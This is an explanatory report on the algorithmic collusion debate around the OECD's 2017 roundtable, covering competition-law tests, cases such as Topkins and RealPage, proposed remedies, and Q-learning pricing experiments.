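# The algorithmic collusion debate around the OECD's 2017 roundtable

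## What did the OECD ask in 2017, and why might algorithms help firms collude?

Algorithmic collusion is coordination between competing firms that pricing software carries out, makes easier or reaches by itself. A pricing algorithm is a program that sets or recommends prices from data such as demand, stock and rivals' prices. Airlines, hotel booking services and ride-hailing companies use such programs, mostly to match prices to demand, which often benefits buyers. Competition authorities worry that if most sellers in a market leave their prices to software that tracks the other sellers, prices might settle well above the competitive level, even though nobody at the firms agreed to anything. Cartel law generally punishes agreements, so it is unclear whether anyone would have broken it.

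The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy countries. Its Competition Committee, where national competition authorities meet, held a roundtable on algorithms and collusion on 23 June 2017, chaired by the economist Frédéric Jenny. The OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018) lists three invited experts: Ariel Ezrachi, a professor of competition law at Oxford; Michal Gal, who directs a forum on law and markets at the University of Haifa; and Avigdor Gal, an engineering professor at the Technion in Israel, who explained the technology. Seven countries sent papers, as did BIAC, which represents business at the OECD.

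Antonio Capobianco, Pedro Gonzaga and Anita Nyeső of the OECD Secretariat wrote the background note, *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017). They asked whether algorithms could make it easier for firms to collude without an agreement, both in markets with few sellers, where economists already saw some risk, and in markets where they did not. If so, authorities might have to rethink what counts as an agreement and who is responsible for the prices a program sets. According to Modrall (2017), in *OECD Workshop Addresses Algorithms and Collusion Issues*, lawyers debating big data had worried that companies could keep rivals out by hoarding data, and now also worried that companies with much the same data could use it to collude.

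### Collusion with and without an agreement

Economists say firms collude when they coordinate to earn more than the competitive benchmark. This benchmark is the price or profit that results when each firm does the best it can in a single round, given its rivals' prices (the Bertrand-Nash equilibrium). A price above the benchmark is called supracompetitive, whatever its cause. Explicit collusion relies on a written or spoken agreement between competitors. Firms can also collude tacitly, without an agreement, when each keeps its price high because it expects rivals to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own.

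If two petrol stations face each other across a road, either owner could win the other's customers for an afternoon by cutting prices. But the other owner can read the sign and match the cut by evening, and then both sell about as much as before at a lower price. If both foresee this, they may keep their prices high without ever having spoken.

The OECD Secretariat wrote that collusion in any form needs three things. The firms need a common policy, such as a price they all charge, and they must monitor whether everyone keeps to it and punish any firm that does not, usually with a price war. The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) still applies this test and traces it to a 1964 article by the economist George Stigler. Members of a cartel can arrange all three at a meeting, but firms that collude tacitly must rely on what they can observe of one another. The usual view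 in 2017 was that they rarely succeed outside transparent markets with high barriers to entry and very few sellers, perhaps only two.

Economists judge collusion by its outcome, but courts look at how the firms reached it. Competition law generally forbids anti-competitive agreements, not high prices, so an authority has to prove an agreement, which lawyers often call a meeting of minds. The US Supreme Court has spoken of "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", and EU courts look for a "concurrence of wills". Neither standard requires a signed document. US judges can infer an agreement from parallel prices if there are also plus factors, meaning further evidence such as communication between the rivals. EU law also covers the "concerted practice", a looser category in which firms have had some contact and cooperate in practice instead of competing. Parallel prices alone are not enough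 under either system, because a petrol station owner who sees a rival's price across the road and decides not to cut is making a sensible decision alone.

The OECD note cites the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, who finds this approach too formalistic because a price above the competitive level has essentially the same economic effects however the firms arrived at it. It also cites Judge Richard Posner, who has warned against treating tacit collusion as if it were express. The disagreement is older than pricing software. It had little practical importance while tacit collusion seemed rare, but the Secretariat feared that software would make it common.

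### What pricing software changes in a market

Economists have a standard list of market features that make collusion easier or harder. The Secretariat went through the list and judged, for each feature, whether algorithms make collusion more or less likely.

| Market feature | Effect of algorithms on collusion | The Secretariat's reasoning, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Unclear | Many firms normally make coordination harder, but software can track many rivals at once |
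| Barriers to entry | Unclear | Incumbents can spot and answer a newcomer sooner; newcomers also get better market data |
| Market transparency | More likely | Firms collect rivals' prices in real time |
| Frequency of interaction | More likely | Sellers can change prices at once, so retaliation comes sooner |
| Demand growth | None | Sellers' software should not directly affect demand |
| Demand fluctuations | None | Same reason |
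| Innovation | Less likely | A better algorithm can itself win customers, and likely disruption makes collusion worth less |
| Cost differences | Less likely | Firms with unequal costs struggle to settle on a price, and the cheapest producer gains least from colluding |

The most developed argument is that algorithms make markets more transparent. A firm that prices by algorithm needs a constant supply of market data, and once a few firms have invested in collecting it, the rest have to do the same or be at a disadvantage. Better data also help firms interpret a rival's price cut. In an ordinary cartel, a member may mistake a rival's response to weak demand for cheating and start a price war. Michal Gal told the roundtable that algorithms can better distinguish the two, which would help colluding firms avoid some of these price wars.

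In its most far-reaching claim, the Secretariat's note called a small number of sellers an important but not a necessary condition for algorithmic collusion. Ezrachi was more guarded. When he described to the roundtable how software could stabilise tacit collusion, he assumed a market with few players, similar products, no threat of entry and no powerful buyers, and he added that most markets are not like that.

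The table gives no weights, so its signs do not show whether algorithms make collusion more likely overall. Capobianco and Gonzaga (2017), who reprinted a version of it that August, wrote that the effect was hard to establish at first sight. The Secretariat still leaned towards concern in its note because it judged that algorithms had changed transparency and speed more than anything else on the list, but it had no measurements to support this. Pricing software also leaves many obstacles to collusion in place. Firms still sell different products, differ in capacity and have loyal customers, and large buyers can use their own algorithms to break up a common price.

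### Monitoring, parallel, signalling and self-learning algorithms

A market may favour collusion and still have none, because somebody has to set it up. The note describes four types of algorithm that could help, and they relate to different parts of the three-part test.

Monitoring algorithms collect rivals' prices, compare them with the agreed price and start the punishment if a firm has undercut it. People still have to agree on the price, so the Secretariat saw little that traditional enforcement could not handle.

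Parallel algorithms make several firms' prices move together. The firms may run the same program, as the poster seller David Topkins and his competitors did on Amazon, or automatically copy a market leader. They may also buy their software from one supplier, which can produce a hub and spoke arrangement, where a common third party coordinates competitors. A shared formula appeals to a cartel because it can adjust prices as costs and demand change, without new rounds of phone calls that could get the firms caught.

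Signalling algorithms announce a price rise in a form that rivals' software can read, which helps firms find a common policy without talking. A firm that raises its price first normally loses sales until the others follow. Software could nearly eliminate that loss, for instance by briefly changing a price in the middle of the night, so that other programs register the change and customers never see it. In a precedent from the early 1990s, US airlines sent their fares, along with the first date each would be on sale, to a shared clearinghouse, the Airline Tariff Publishing Company. According to the US Department of Justice, the airlines used those dates to announce increases weeks ahead and went through with them when rivals had matched. In a settlement, the airlines gave up most advance announcements.

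Self-learning algorithms try out prices, observe the profits and adapt to what rivals do. In principle, they might arrive at a high common price although nobody programmed them to, and the software would then perform all three tasks. This type of algorithm made the subject famous, but the note had the least evidence for it. That evidence came from the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate and each would gain in any single round by refusing. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had run a computer tournament of this game, won by tit for tat, a program that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The entrants had not coordinated their programs. The result is suggestive, but the game offers only two moves, whereas a market has many possible prices and shifting demand, and people had written tit for tat by hand.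 The Secretariat conceded that it was "still not clear how machine learning algorithms may actually reach a collusive outcome". The best-known pricing experiments with Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method, came after the roundtable.

### The retaliation-lag model

An annex to the OECD note contains a short model of why speed matters. In the model, one firm in a colluding group is thinking of cheating. Its yearly profit is πM while the collusion lasts, πD while it undercuts the others and they have not yet responded, and πC under competition, which begins when they respond and then lasts for good. Each of these profits is constant. The rivals need time T to detect the price cut and a further time L to react. The discount rate r measures how much less a firm values money that arrives later.

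A firm that stays loyal earns πM for ever, which is worth πM/r today. A firm that cheats earns πD for a period of length T + L and πC from then on. Collusion holds if the first stream is worth at least as much as the second. With both sides multiplied by r, the condition is

πM ≥ πD − (πD − πC) · e^(−r(T + L))

The right-hand side is an average of the cheating profit and the competitive profit, weighted by the lag. If rivals are slow to respond, it is close to πD, and cheating is more profitable than colluding. As T and L shrink, it falls towards πC. When the lag is zero, the condition becomes πM ≥ πC, which is true whenever collusion is more profitable than competition. The Secretariat concluded that in a perfectly transparent market with instant retaliation, any number of firms can always sustain collusion.

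A worked example, which is not in the note, gives an idea of the magnitudes. Suppose n identical sellers split the monopoly profit equally. A cheater takes the whole market until the others retaliate, after which nobody earns anything. Then πM is πD/n, πC is zero, and the condition becomes

T + L ≤ −ln(1 − 1/n) / r

At a discount rate of 10% a year, ten firms can sustain collusion as long as retaliation comes within about 1.05 years. A hundred firms need it within 37 days. If retaliation takes a single day, up to roughly 3,650 firms can sustain collusion.

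These limits are very loose. Ten sellers who could change prices only once a month would meet them easily, yet economists do not think that markets with ten sellers are usually collusive. So if the example is even roughly right, something other than slow retaliation normally keeps such markets competitive, and faster software would not remove it. The limits are tighter if the collusion might collapse anyway, for example because a new product could wipe out the market. In this model, a constant risk of that kind works like a higher discount rate. At an effective rate of 100% a year, the limit drops to about 38 days for ten firms and under four days for a hundred, and the speed of software could then make a difference.

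The model also assumes that the firms are already colluding. It shows that none of them would then want to leave, but not how they began. With instant retaliation, firms can sustain a whole range of prices in equilibrium, including the competitive price, so the model does not show that they will reach the high one. The Secretariat acknowledged much of this and called its assumptions strong. A cartel will not form if every firm waits for the others to start it, and the Secretariat cited work by the game theorist Reinhard Selten on why a firm in a crowded industry may prefer to stay outside and profit from the high prices that the members maintain.

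### The evidence in 2017 and the OECD's later view

Pricing software was already in use by then. The European Commission had just finished an inquiry into online retail, and its officials told the OECD roundtable that half of the retailers tracked competitors' online prices and that about 70% of those, or roughly a third of all the retailers, used software to do so. The background note quotes the Commission's own report, which says that a majority of retailers tracked prices and that two thirds of them used software that also adjusted their own prices. When a program only reports rivals' prices, a person still decides how to respond. Later surveys fit the officials' more modest account better. The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) gathered studies from several countries, some of them small, with data from 2015 to 2021. A substantial minority of firms used software to monitor prices,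 but most of those changed their own prices by hand or treated the software's output as a recommendation.

None of this shows that prices were higher. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018) presents the Commission's tracking figure as evidence that automated tools could facilitate tacit collusion, but the figure doesn't support that conclusion, because a retailer also needs to know its rivals' prices to undercut them. The same document mentions an expert's account of petrol stations in Australia, Chile and Germany that were able to raise prices after real-time prices went online. This is more relevant evidence, but it concerns the publication of prices and shows little about algorithms. The background note acknowledged that there was "still no empirical evidence" of what algorithms did to prices or competition in real markets. Jenny closed the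 session by saying that the subject was at a "very exploratory stage" and that the committee might return to it once there was more experience.

The OECD returned to the subject in June 2023. By then economists had published experiments with self-learning algorithms and a study of German petrol stations, so the Secretariat no longer relied on theory alone. In 2017 it had considered self-learning programs the most troubling of the four types, but the 2023 note describes the size of that threat as "still disputed" and reports that the Secretariat knew of no case of autonomous tacit collusion. The biggest threat now seemed to be several competitors using pricing software from the same supplier, which the 2017 note had covered in one paragraph. The German study and US complaints about software that recommends hotel rates and apartment rents had prompted this change.

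The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a background note for a meeting that December, extends the discussion to generative AI. It repeats the earlier argument that AI increases transparency and speed, but calls the effects ambiguous because quick access to rivals' data can also make firms more efficient. It considers the risk of collusion greater where competitors share pricing software or a model provider. Tacit coordination by generative AI is possible "so far hypothetically", and very few antitrust cases of any kind had arisen from firms' use of AI by then.

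## Which kinds of algorithmic collusion can competition law reach?

Lawyers usually classify algorithmic collusion using four scenarios from the book *Virtual Competition* (2016), which Ariel Ezrachi wrote with Maurice Stucke, a law professor at the University of Tennessee. *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (Ezrachi and Stucke, 2017) calls them the messenger, hub and spoke, the predictable agent and the digital eye. In each successive scenario, people delegate more of the pricing to software and leave less evidence of an agreement.

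| Scenario | Who decides the price | Evidence of an agreement | Does cartel law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | People at competing firms, who agree on it and have software carry it out | Their conversations, and the code | Yes |
| Hub and spoke | One supplier's software, which sets or recommends prices for several competitors | Each firm's contract with the supplier, plus any sign that the firms knew of each other's | Sometimes |
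| Predictable agent | Each firm alone, through software that follows rivals' increases and answers their cuts | None between the firms, though internal documents may show the purpose | Generally not |
| Digital eye | Self-learning software whose only instruction is a goal, such as maximum profit | None, and perhaps no intent either | Generally not |

Ezrachi and Stucke, in *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (2020), report a general consensus on the messenger and hub-and-spoke scenarios. The dispute is about the other two, tacit collusion and the digital eye. At the OECD roundtable, Ezrachi presented only three scenarios, with no separate digital eye, and said that most markets lack the conditions for tacit collusion.

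### Messenger: the poster cartels

In April 2015 the US Department of Justice charged David Topkins, a director at a Californian seller of posters and framed art, with fixing prices on Amazon Marketplace, Amazon's site for outside sellers. The charge, *United States of America v. David Topkins* (2015), covers September 2013 to January 2014. The poster sellers used commercial pricing software that collected competitors' prices for a product and applied the seller's rules. Topkins and people at rival firms discussed the prices of certain posters, agreed to fix them, and agreed to adopt specific algorithms so that those prices would change together. Topkins wrote code that made his company's software keep to the agreement. The conspirators kept exchanging information about prices and sales, partly to check that the algorithms were working.

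Topkins agreed to plead guilty. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015), filed on 30 April, the two sides put the volume of commerce at only $575,000. The sentencing guidelines gave a range of six to twelve months in prison and a fine of $20,000 to $28,750. The government agreed to recommend the minimum fine, and Topkins promised to cooperate with the wider investigation. The case became famous because it was, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, the antitrust division's first criminal prosecution of a conspiracy aimed at e-commerce.

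The case is a poor guide to autonomous collusion, however. US law condemns a price-fixing agreement even if it fails, so the sellers had broken the law once they agreed, and Topkins would have been just as guilty if he had changed every price by hand. Before the code ran, people had already settled on a collusive price and how rivals would react, so the software did not have to learn either. Gal's (2017) paper for the roundtable, *Algorithmic-facilitated Coordination*, therefore gave the algorithms in the case "a secondary role".

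The British Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided a parallel case in August 2016. Two poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Trod accepted a fine of £163,371, and GB eye was not fined because it had reported the cartel. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), a note for that year's G7 competition summit, describes a similar British case in energy. Two suppliers had agreed not to pursue each other's customers and used shared software to block any attempt to do so.

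Software can still make such cartels harder to prove, because people who have automated an agreement may need to talk to each other less. But an authority that obtains the code has a new kind of evidence.

### Hub and spoke: RealPage, Cendyn and the new state laws

Competitors that buy pricing software from the same supplier each have a contract with it, but under US law they form a cartel only if they also have an understanding with each other. The US government wrote in its roundtable paper, which Ezrachi and Stucke quote, that the separate contracts could help prove this if each firm signed on the common understanding that all its competitors would use the identical algorithm. Firms that independently and unknowingly adopted similar algorithms would probably not be liable, even if their prices became more interdependent.

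This leaves out a firm that independently chooses to buy the software, knowing that its rivals use it. Jenny, the roundtable's chair, put roughly this case to the US delegation. According to the OECD's summary, Department of Justice officials replied that they would look for documents showing that a firm knew its competitors used the same or a similar algorithm. Ezrachi countered with the example of a supplier that has the best pricing algorithm and advertises it everywhere. Every firm would then know about the others, but buying the product would be rational for each of them anyway, so knowledge alone is weak evidence that they agreed.

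US courts have since faced both versions of the problem. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Stucke (2023) told a US Senate committee that RealPage was responsible for pricing 8% of the country's rental units. From late 2022, renters filed class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, alleging that the landlords supplied confidential data about their own rents and used the recommendations to raise rents together. In December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let the main claims go ahead. He inferred a possible agreement largely because each landlord had given RealPage its own data knowing that the company required the same from competitors. Ordinary price fixing is automatically illegal, but he declined to treat this arrangement the same way, so the renters would have had to show that it harmed competition on balance.

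The court has approved the class settlements in the RealPage rent-pricing case, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 cited in Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The fund is $359,925,000, for tenants whose landlords licensed RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

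The Department of Justice has a separate case in North Carolina, where it proposed a settlement with RealPage in November 2025. Under the terms set out in the OECD's 2026 note on information sharing, the software could no longer use competitors' non-public, competitively sensitive data when it recommends a rent. RealPage could train its models on non-public data only if the data were at least 12 months old and did not come from active leases. It would also have to drop features that limit a landlord's independence in setting rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. In May 2026 the settlement still needed the court's approval, and the claims against some landlords were continuing. Others had settled, including a landlord owned by the investment firm Blackstone, as Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports.

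These terms set fairly detailed rules for one company, but a settlement does not set a precedent. For the renters, the leading US case on shared pricing software has therefore ended without a ruling on whether the landlords had fixed prices.

*Gibson v. Cendyn* did produce a ruling, though on weaker facts. Las Vegas hotel guests sued several hotel operators on the Strip and Cendyn, which supplied the operators with software that recommends room rates. A district court found no plausible agreement among the hotels, partly because they had started using the software at different times and could reject its recommendations. The guests appealed only on the claim that the hotels' licences with Cendyn themselves restrained trade. In August 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, rejected that claim too. The guests did not contend that Cendyn passed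 one hotel's confidential data to another, and the judges held that competitors may each choose the same software even if prices rise as a result. They did not rule on hotels that pool confidential data or agree among themselves to use a tool, so *Gibson* does not contradict the Tennessee decision. The case resembles Ezrachi's example of the well-advertised algorithm.

California and New York both changed their laws in October 2025. California's statute, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It applies to any pricing method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. Firms may not use or distribute such a method as part of a conspiracy, or coerce anyone into adopting its recommended price. The statute also makes it easier to bring a case under the state's antitrust law, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.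 New York's statute took effect in December 2025 and applies only to housing. It covers software that gathers rents or similar data from several landlords and recommends what to charge. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such recommendations can be found to have broken the law without proof of a separate understanding with other landlords. RealPage challenged the New York law in federal court in November 2025 as a restriction on speech.

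California still requires a conspiracy or coercion but makes the conspiracy easier to plead. New York largely removes the need to show an agreement among competitors, but only in one industry.

European law can reach some of these cases through the looser concept of a concerted practice. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system sent travel agencies a message that it would cap online discounts at 3%, then built the cap into the system. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they publicly distanced themselves, reported it or produced other evidence to the contrary. The technical cap alone did not prove that an agency knew. EU and British guidance also warns that subscribing to a pricing tool that uses rivals' confidential data can be an unlawful exchange of information. An independently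 chosen tool that uses only public data is much harder to challenge.

### Predictable agent and digital eye: is there an enforcement gap?

In the predictable agent scenario, each firm programs its own software, without a common supplier, to follow price increases and punish cuts. Because every firm can foresee the others' reactions, none expects to gain from a discount. In the digital eye scenario, a self-learning program with a wide view of the market finds that strategy on its own while optimizing for profit.

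In *Algorithmic Collusion*, their paper for the roundtable, Ezrachi and Stucke (2017) thought that software might extend tacit collusion from markets with two sellers to markets with five or six. That would be a large change according to a maxim they quote but doubt: tacit collusion is frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more.

If it did happen, they wrote, cartel law would normally not apply. Some other powers do not depend on an agreement. The CMA, for example, can investigate a whole market and impose remedies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair methods of competition, but a 1984 appeals court ruling requires it to show something oppressive when there is no tacit or express agreement, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of any legitimate business reason. A firm can nearly always give a business reason for using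 pricing software.

US officials saw little need for new law. In a speech in May 2017, Maureen Ohlhausen, then the FTC's acting chairman, suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob isn't allowed to collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either. At the roundtable, the FTC's delegates likewise said the problem was human decisions to restrain competition, and that the antitrust laws were flexible enough. The Department of Justice said it had no information on how many cases would fall into the supposed gap. The business committee BIAC had written that it was "not convinced that there is any enforcement gap", and its delegates added that nobody could settle the question without knowing the size of the problem.

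Ezrachi replied that legislators had designed the law around human decision-making, to catch agreements and not to condemn rational reactions to a market. He did not want to stretch "agreement" to cover tacit collusion, because this could harm legal certainty and economic analysis.

Ohlhausen's test works well for hub and spoke, since her Bob is a consultant to the whole industry. If Bob instead works for one petrol station and matches every price cut he sees on the sign across the road, he is acting legally, so by her test an algorithm may do the same. That is correct under current law, but it also shows what worries Ezrachi. Allowing this conduct costs buyers little if Bob is slow, makes mistakes and rarely keeps prices up for long. It could cost them much more if software did his job reliably in many markets. Much of the disagreement was therefore about facts that neither side had in 2017.

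Some economists thought algorithms would not produce collusion beyond the law's reach. Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis argued that firms find it hard to coordinate without communicating, even in simple games, and others concluded that algorithms that cannot communicate pose no new problem. Ezrachi and Stucke answered that courts and authorities have long accepted that durable tacit collusion occurs in ordinary markets, and that authorities may block mergers that make it more likely. If collusion required communication, judges could treat parallel high prices as a sign of secret contact, but neither US nor EU law presumes this.

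Michal Gal argued that existing law could reach some of these cases without treating all tacit collusion as illegal. Lawyers already use the term "facilitating practices" for avoidable steps that make coordination easier. A shop's promise to match any lower price is an example, because rivals then know that a discount will win them few customers. Some jurisdictions infer an agreement when competitors adopt such practices in parallel and buyers get no benefit from them. Gal proposed treating certain algorithms, or parts of them, in the same way. A court can order a firm to remove a function from its software far more easily than it can order the firm to ignore its rivals.

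She wanted to relax the condition about benefits, since almost any pricing software saves labour and would pass. An authority would instead ask whether the algorithm noticeably helps firms reach or keep a jointly profitable price, whether there are good reasons for using it, and whether those reasons outweigh the harm and depend on the harmful function. Where prices were high and parallel, five things would justify a closer look:

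- firms knowingly use similar algorithms although better ones are available
- they knowingly rely on similar data, or make it easier for rivals to see important data
- they train learning algorithms on similar cases
- their software adjusts prices to a similar benchmark, such as one seller's price
- they reveal their algorithms or databases

Gal would not exempt self-learning programs, because a supplier should not be able to hide behind its algorithm. She conceded that it is hard to define what the law should forbid, and cited the legal scholar Phillip Areeda's rule of thumb that a lawyer should be able to explain a prohibition in fewer than twenty words. Her list comes closer to meeting that standard than a ban on tacit collusion would, but it suits the predictable agent better than the digital eye. A program that one firm trains alone, on its own data, might show none of the five signs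 and still learn to keep prices high.

Authorities have not yet had to settle whether firms are responsible for what self-learning programs do, which the OECD described in 2025 as an open debate. The few G7 cases it could cite were mainly about price fixing, information exchange and hub-and-spoke arrangements.

### Proposed remedies and the objections to them

Ezrachi suggested that authorities audit algorithms, for instance by running them in a closed test environment to see whether prices converge. His paper with Stucke lists many difficulties with such audits. An authority might not be able to tell whether a firm had submitted the program it really used, and a learning program would keep changing after the audit. There would also be many programs to check, and it may be impossible to work out the likely effects of a neural network. Avigdor Gal, the engineer on the panel, preferred to audit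 the data that go into an algorithm. Ezrachi also suggested an "incubator", in which an authority would try to reproduce a market's prices with its own algorithm to learn what instructions produce them.

He also proposed slowing price changes so that software could not match a rival's discount at once, giving the discounter time to win customers. In the Secretariat's background note, Capobianco, Gonzaga and Nyeső objected that forced delays would stop prices from adjusting quickly to supply and demand. They also objected to limits on what firms may publish online, because buyers would lose information too.

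The Secretariat's own model of retaliation gives another reason to doubt that a delay would help much. With two identical sellers, collusion holds as long as the response to a price cut comes within about eight months, even at an effective discount rate of 100% a year. A delay of a few days would not break it up, and tacit collusion is most likely in markets with two sellers. The model is crude, but a delay would seem to help mainly in markets with many sellers.

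Sponsored entry, another of Ezrachi's suggestions, means helping a new competitor enter the market to disrupt the common price. This could work if the newcomer had a reason to keep undercutting the incumbents. It might not have one, because the incumbents' software can quickly detect and respond to its price cuts, and the newcomer may soon earn more by following their prices.

Design rules would restrict what the software may react to. The Secretariat gave the example of algorithms that ignore the latest price changes, or the prices of individual rivals, but can still respond to the industry average. It thought such rules might interfere less with competition than forced delays, but could still hold back innovation in pricing software. An authority would also have to check that firms complied, which would raise most of the same problems as auditing.

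## Can pricing algorithms learn to collude without being told to?

In 2017 the OECD had little evidence that self-learning programs could find a collusive price by themselves. The economist Bruno Salcedo had argued in 2015 that algorithms would inevitably collude, but his model assumed that each firm could periodically read its rival's program and that the rival could not quickly change it. Others thought that independent programs would usually fail to collude.

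### The early skeptics

Ittoo and Petit's *Algorithmic Pricing Agents and Tacit Collusion* (2017) examined Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of estimated long-run payoffs for each action in each situation. It suits a single learner in a stable environment, where under certain conditions it will eventually find the best strategy. If a rival is also learning, the environment keeps changing and that guarantee no longer holds. Ittoo and Petit concluded that the simple version of Q-learning "breaks down" in a market with several learners.

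Ittoo and Petit did not expect much more from versions of Q-learning built for several learners. In Nash Q-learning, a program keeps a table for each competitor as well as its own. To fill in those tables, it has to observe competitors' profits, which are normally private, and the tables grow exponentially with the number of firms. There may also be many equilibria, with nothing to make the programs settle on the same one. Ittoo and Petit conceded that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network instead of a table, might remove some of these obstacles.

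Schwalbe (2018), in *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion*, relied more on laboratory experiments in which people act as sellers. Many of these show that communication is vital to collusion once there are more than two firms. Algorithms had so far learned to communicate only in a limited way. He thought authorities should focus on more pressing problems, such as dominant online platforms.

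Kühn and Tadelis (2018) likewise doubted that sellers could coordinate without communicating, since neither seller knows what price the other has in mind or how the other would react to a price cut. Kühn and David Cooper had studied this in people and found, according to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2019), that talking helps partly because it makes clear whether the players really mean to punish a cheater. Programs that set prices independently do not communicate with each other, so they lack this information.

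### How the Q-learning experiment worked

In 2018, a year after the roundtable, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello circulated a working paper in which they ran the simple version of Q-learning in a simulated market. They published it in 2020 as *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*.

Two firms sell similar but not identical products that each cost 1 to make. The competitive price is about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. In each round, each firm's pricing program sets one of 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Its memory holds only the two prices from the previous round, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and each program's table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. The programs start with no information about demand, cannot communicate and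 are not instructed to collude.

After each round a program updates one cell, the one for the price it has just charged in the situation it was in:

new Q = (1 − α) · Q + α · (profit + δ · best next Q)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. The discount factor δ is the value now of a unit of profit earned one round later. "Best next Q" is the highest estimate in the table for the situation that the two new prices create. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old estimate is 5.0, the firm earns 0.30, and the best estimate for the next situation is 5.4. The new estimate is 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.4) = 4.25 + 0.8145 = 5.0645. The estimate rises slightly because the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the next situation is 5.43, which is more than the old estimate of 5.0.

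With this rule, a program can learn to avoid price cuts. A cut brings a high profit in that round, but if the rival tends to respond with a low price, the next situation has a low value, and the update factors that value into the estimate for the cut. After enough repetitions, the high price has the better estimate.

The programs also have to experiment to discover any of this. They start by choosing prices at random and then choose the price with the best estimate more and more often. Calvano and colleagues ended a session when neither program's preferred price in any of the 225 situations had changed for 100,000 rounds. Ittoo and Petit had pointed out that no theorem guarantees this will happen, but it did in nearly every session.

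The economists measured the profit gain, which is 0% at the competitive benchmark and 100% at the monopoly outcome. They tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which experimentation fades, and the average gain was between 70% and 90%. They then changed the market for one representative combination.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
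| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
| Two firms with large random swings in demand | 70% |
| Two firms choosing among 100 prices | 70% |
| A firm that enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

The results for three and four firms fit poorly with Schwalbe's argument, because these programs could not communicate. Part of the drop in the gain may come from poorer learning, since the table has over 750,000 cells with four firms. When the economists let three programs experiment more, the gain rose to about 75%.

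The coordination problem that Kühn and Tadelis described still showed up in the results. Although the two programs started out identical, they ended up charging the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In the others, they settled on different prices or moved through a short cycle, and the price level varied from session to session. The programs reached high prices through trial and error, but they seldom found the best one.

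### Collusion or poor learning?

A high price does not prove collusion, because a program that has learned badly may also charge too much. In 2008 the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning programs restricted output, which raises prices. But the programs restricted it even more when they had no memory and no regard for the future, conditions under which collusion cannot work.

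To tell the two apart, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its price too. If it had been charging 1.78, for example, it typically dropped to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the program that made it, typically by 3% or 4%.

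When the economists lowered one program's price only slightly, both programs went even lower in the next round before raising their prices again. This makes sense as a punishment, whereas programs that were simply drifting back to their usual prices would not have gone lower first.

The economists also removed the conditions that collusion needs. Programs without memory cannot punish a price cut, and they earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. When δ fell to 0.35, so that future profits hardly counted, the profit gain fell to 16%. Up to about 12 percentage points of that could be due to rounding, because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 available. So the programs could learn to compete when competing was the only sensible strategy.

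The punishment was imperfect. In about half of the sessions, each program's strategy was an exact best response to the other's along the path they had settled on, and the average loss from falling short was only 0.2%. With random entry and exit, fewer than 10% of sessions met that standard, and a sizable share of price cuts were profitable. Some of the high prices in that market may therefore reflect poor learning rather than collusion.

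### Objections to the Q-learning results

Learning took about 850,000 rounds at the midpoint of the range of settings, or about eight years if the programs set a price every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues answered that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that a firm could first train its program in a simulation. They tested the second idea by pairing trained programs with new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original time. Training in advance therefore helps, but a tenth of eight years is still most of a year, and costs and demand in a real market would have changed by then.

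A firm would also have little reason to tolerate a program that sets random prices for months. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists long, costly training and the risk of exploitation by competitors as barriers to adoption, citing work by Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel, among others. Calvano and colleagues found that rivals could gain little by exploiting a program that had finished learning, but they did not settle what a clever rival could do while it was still learning.

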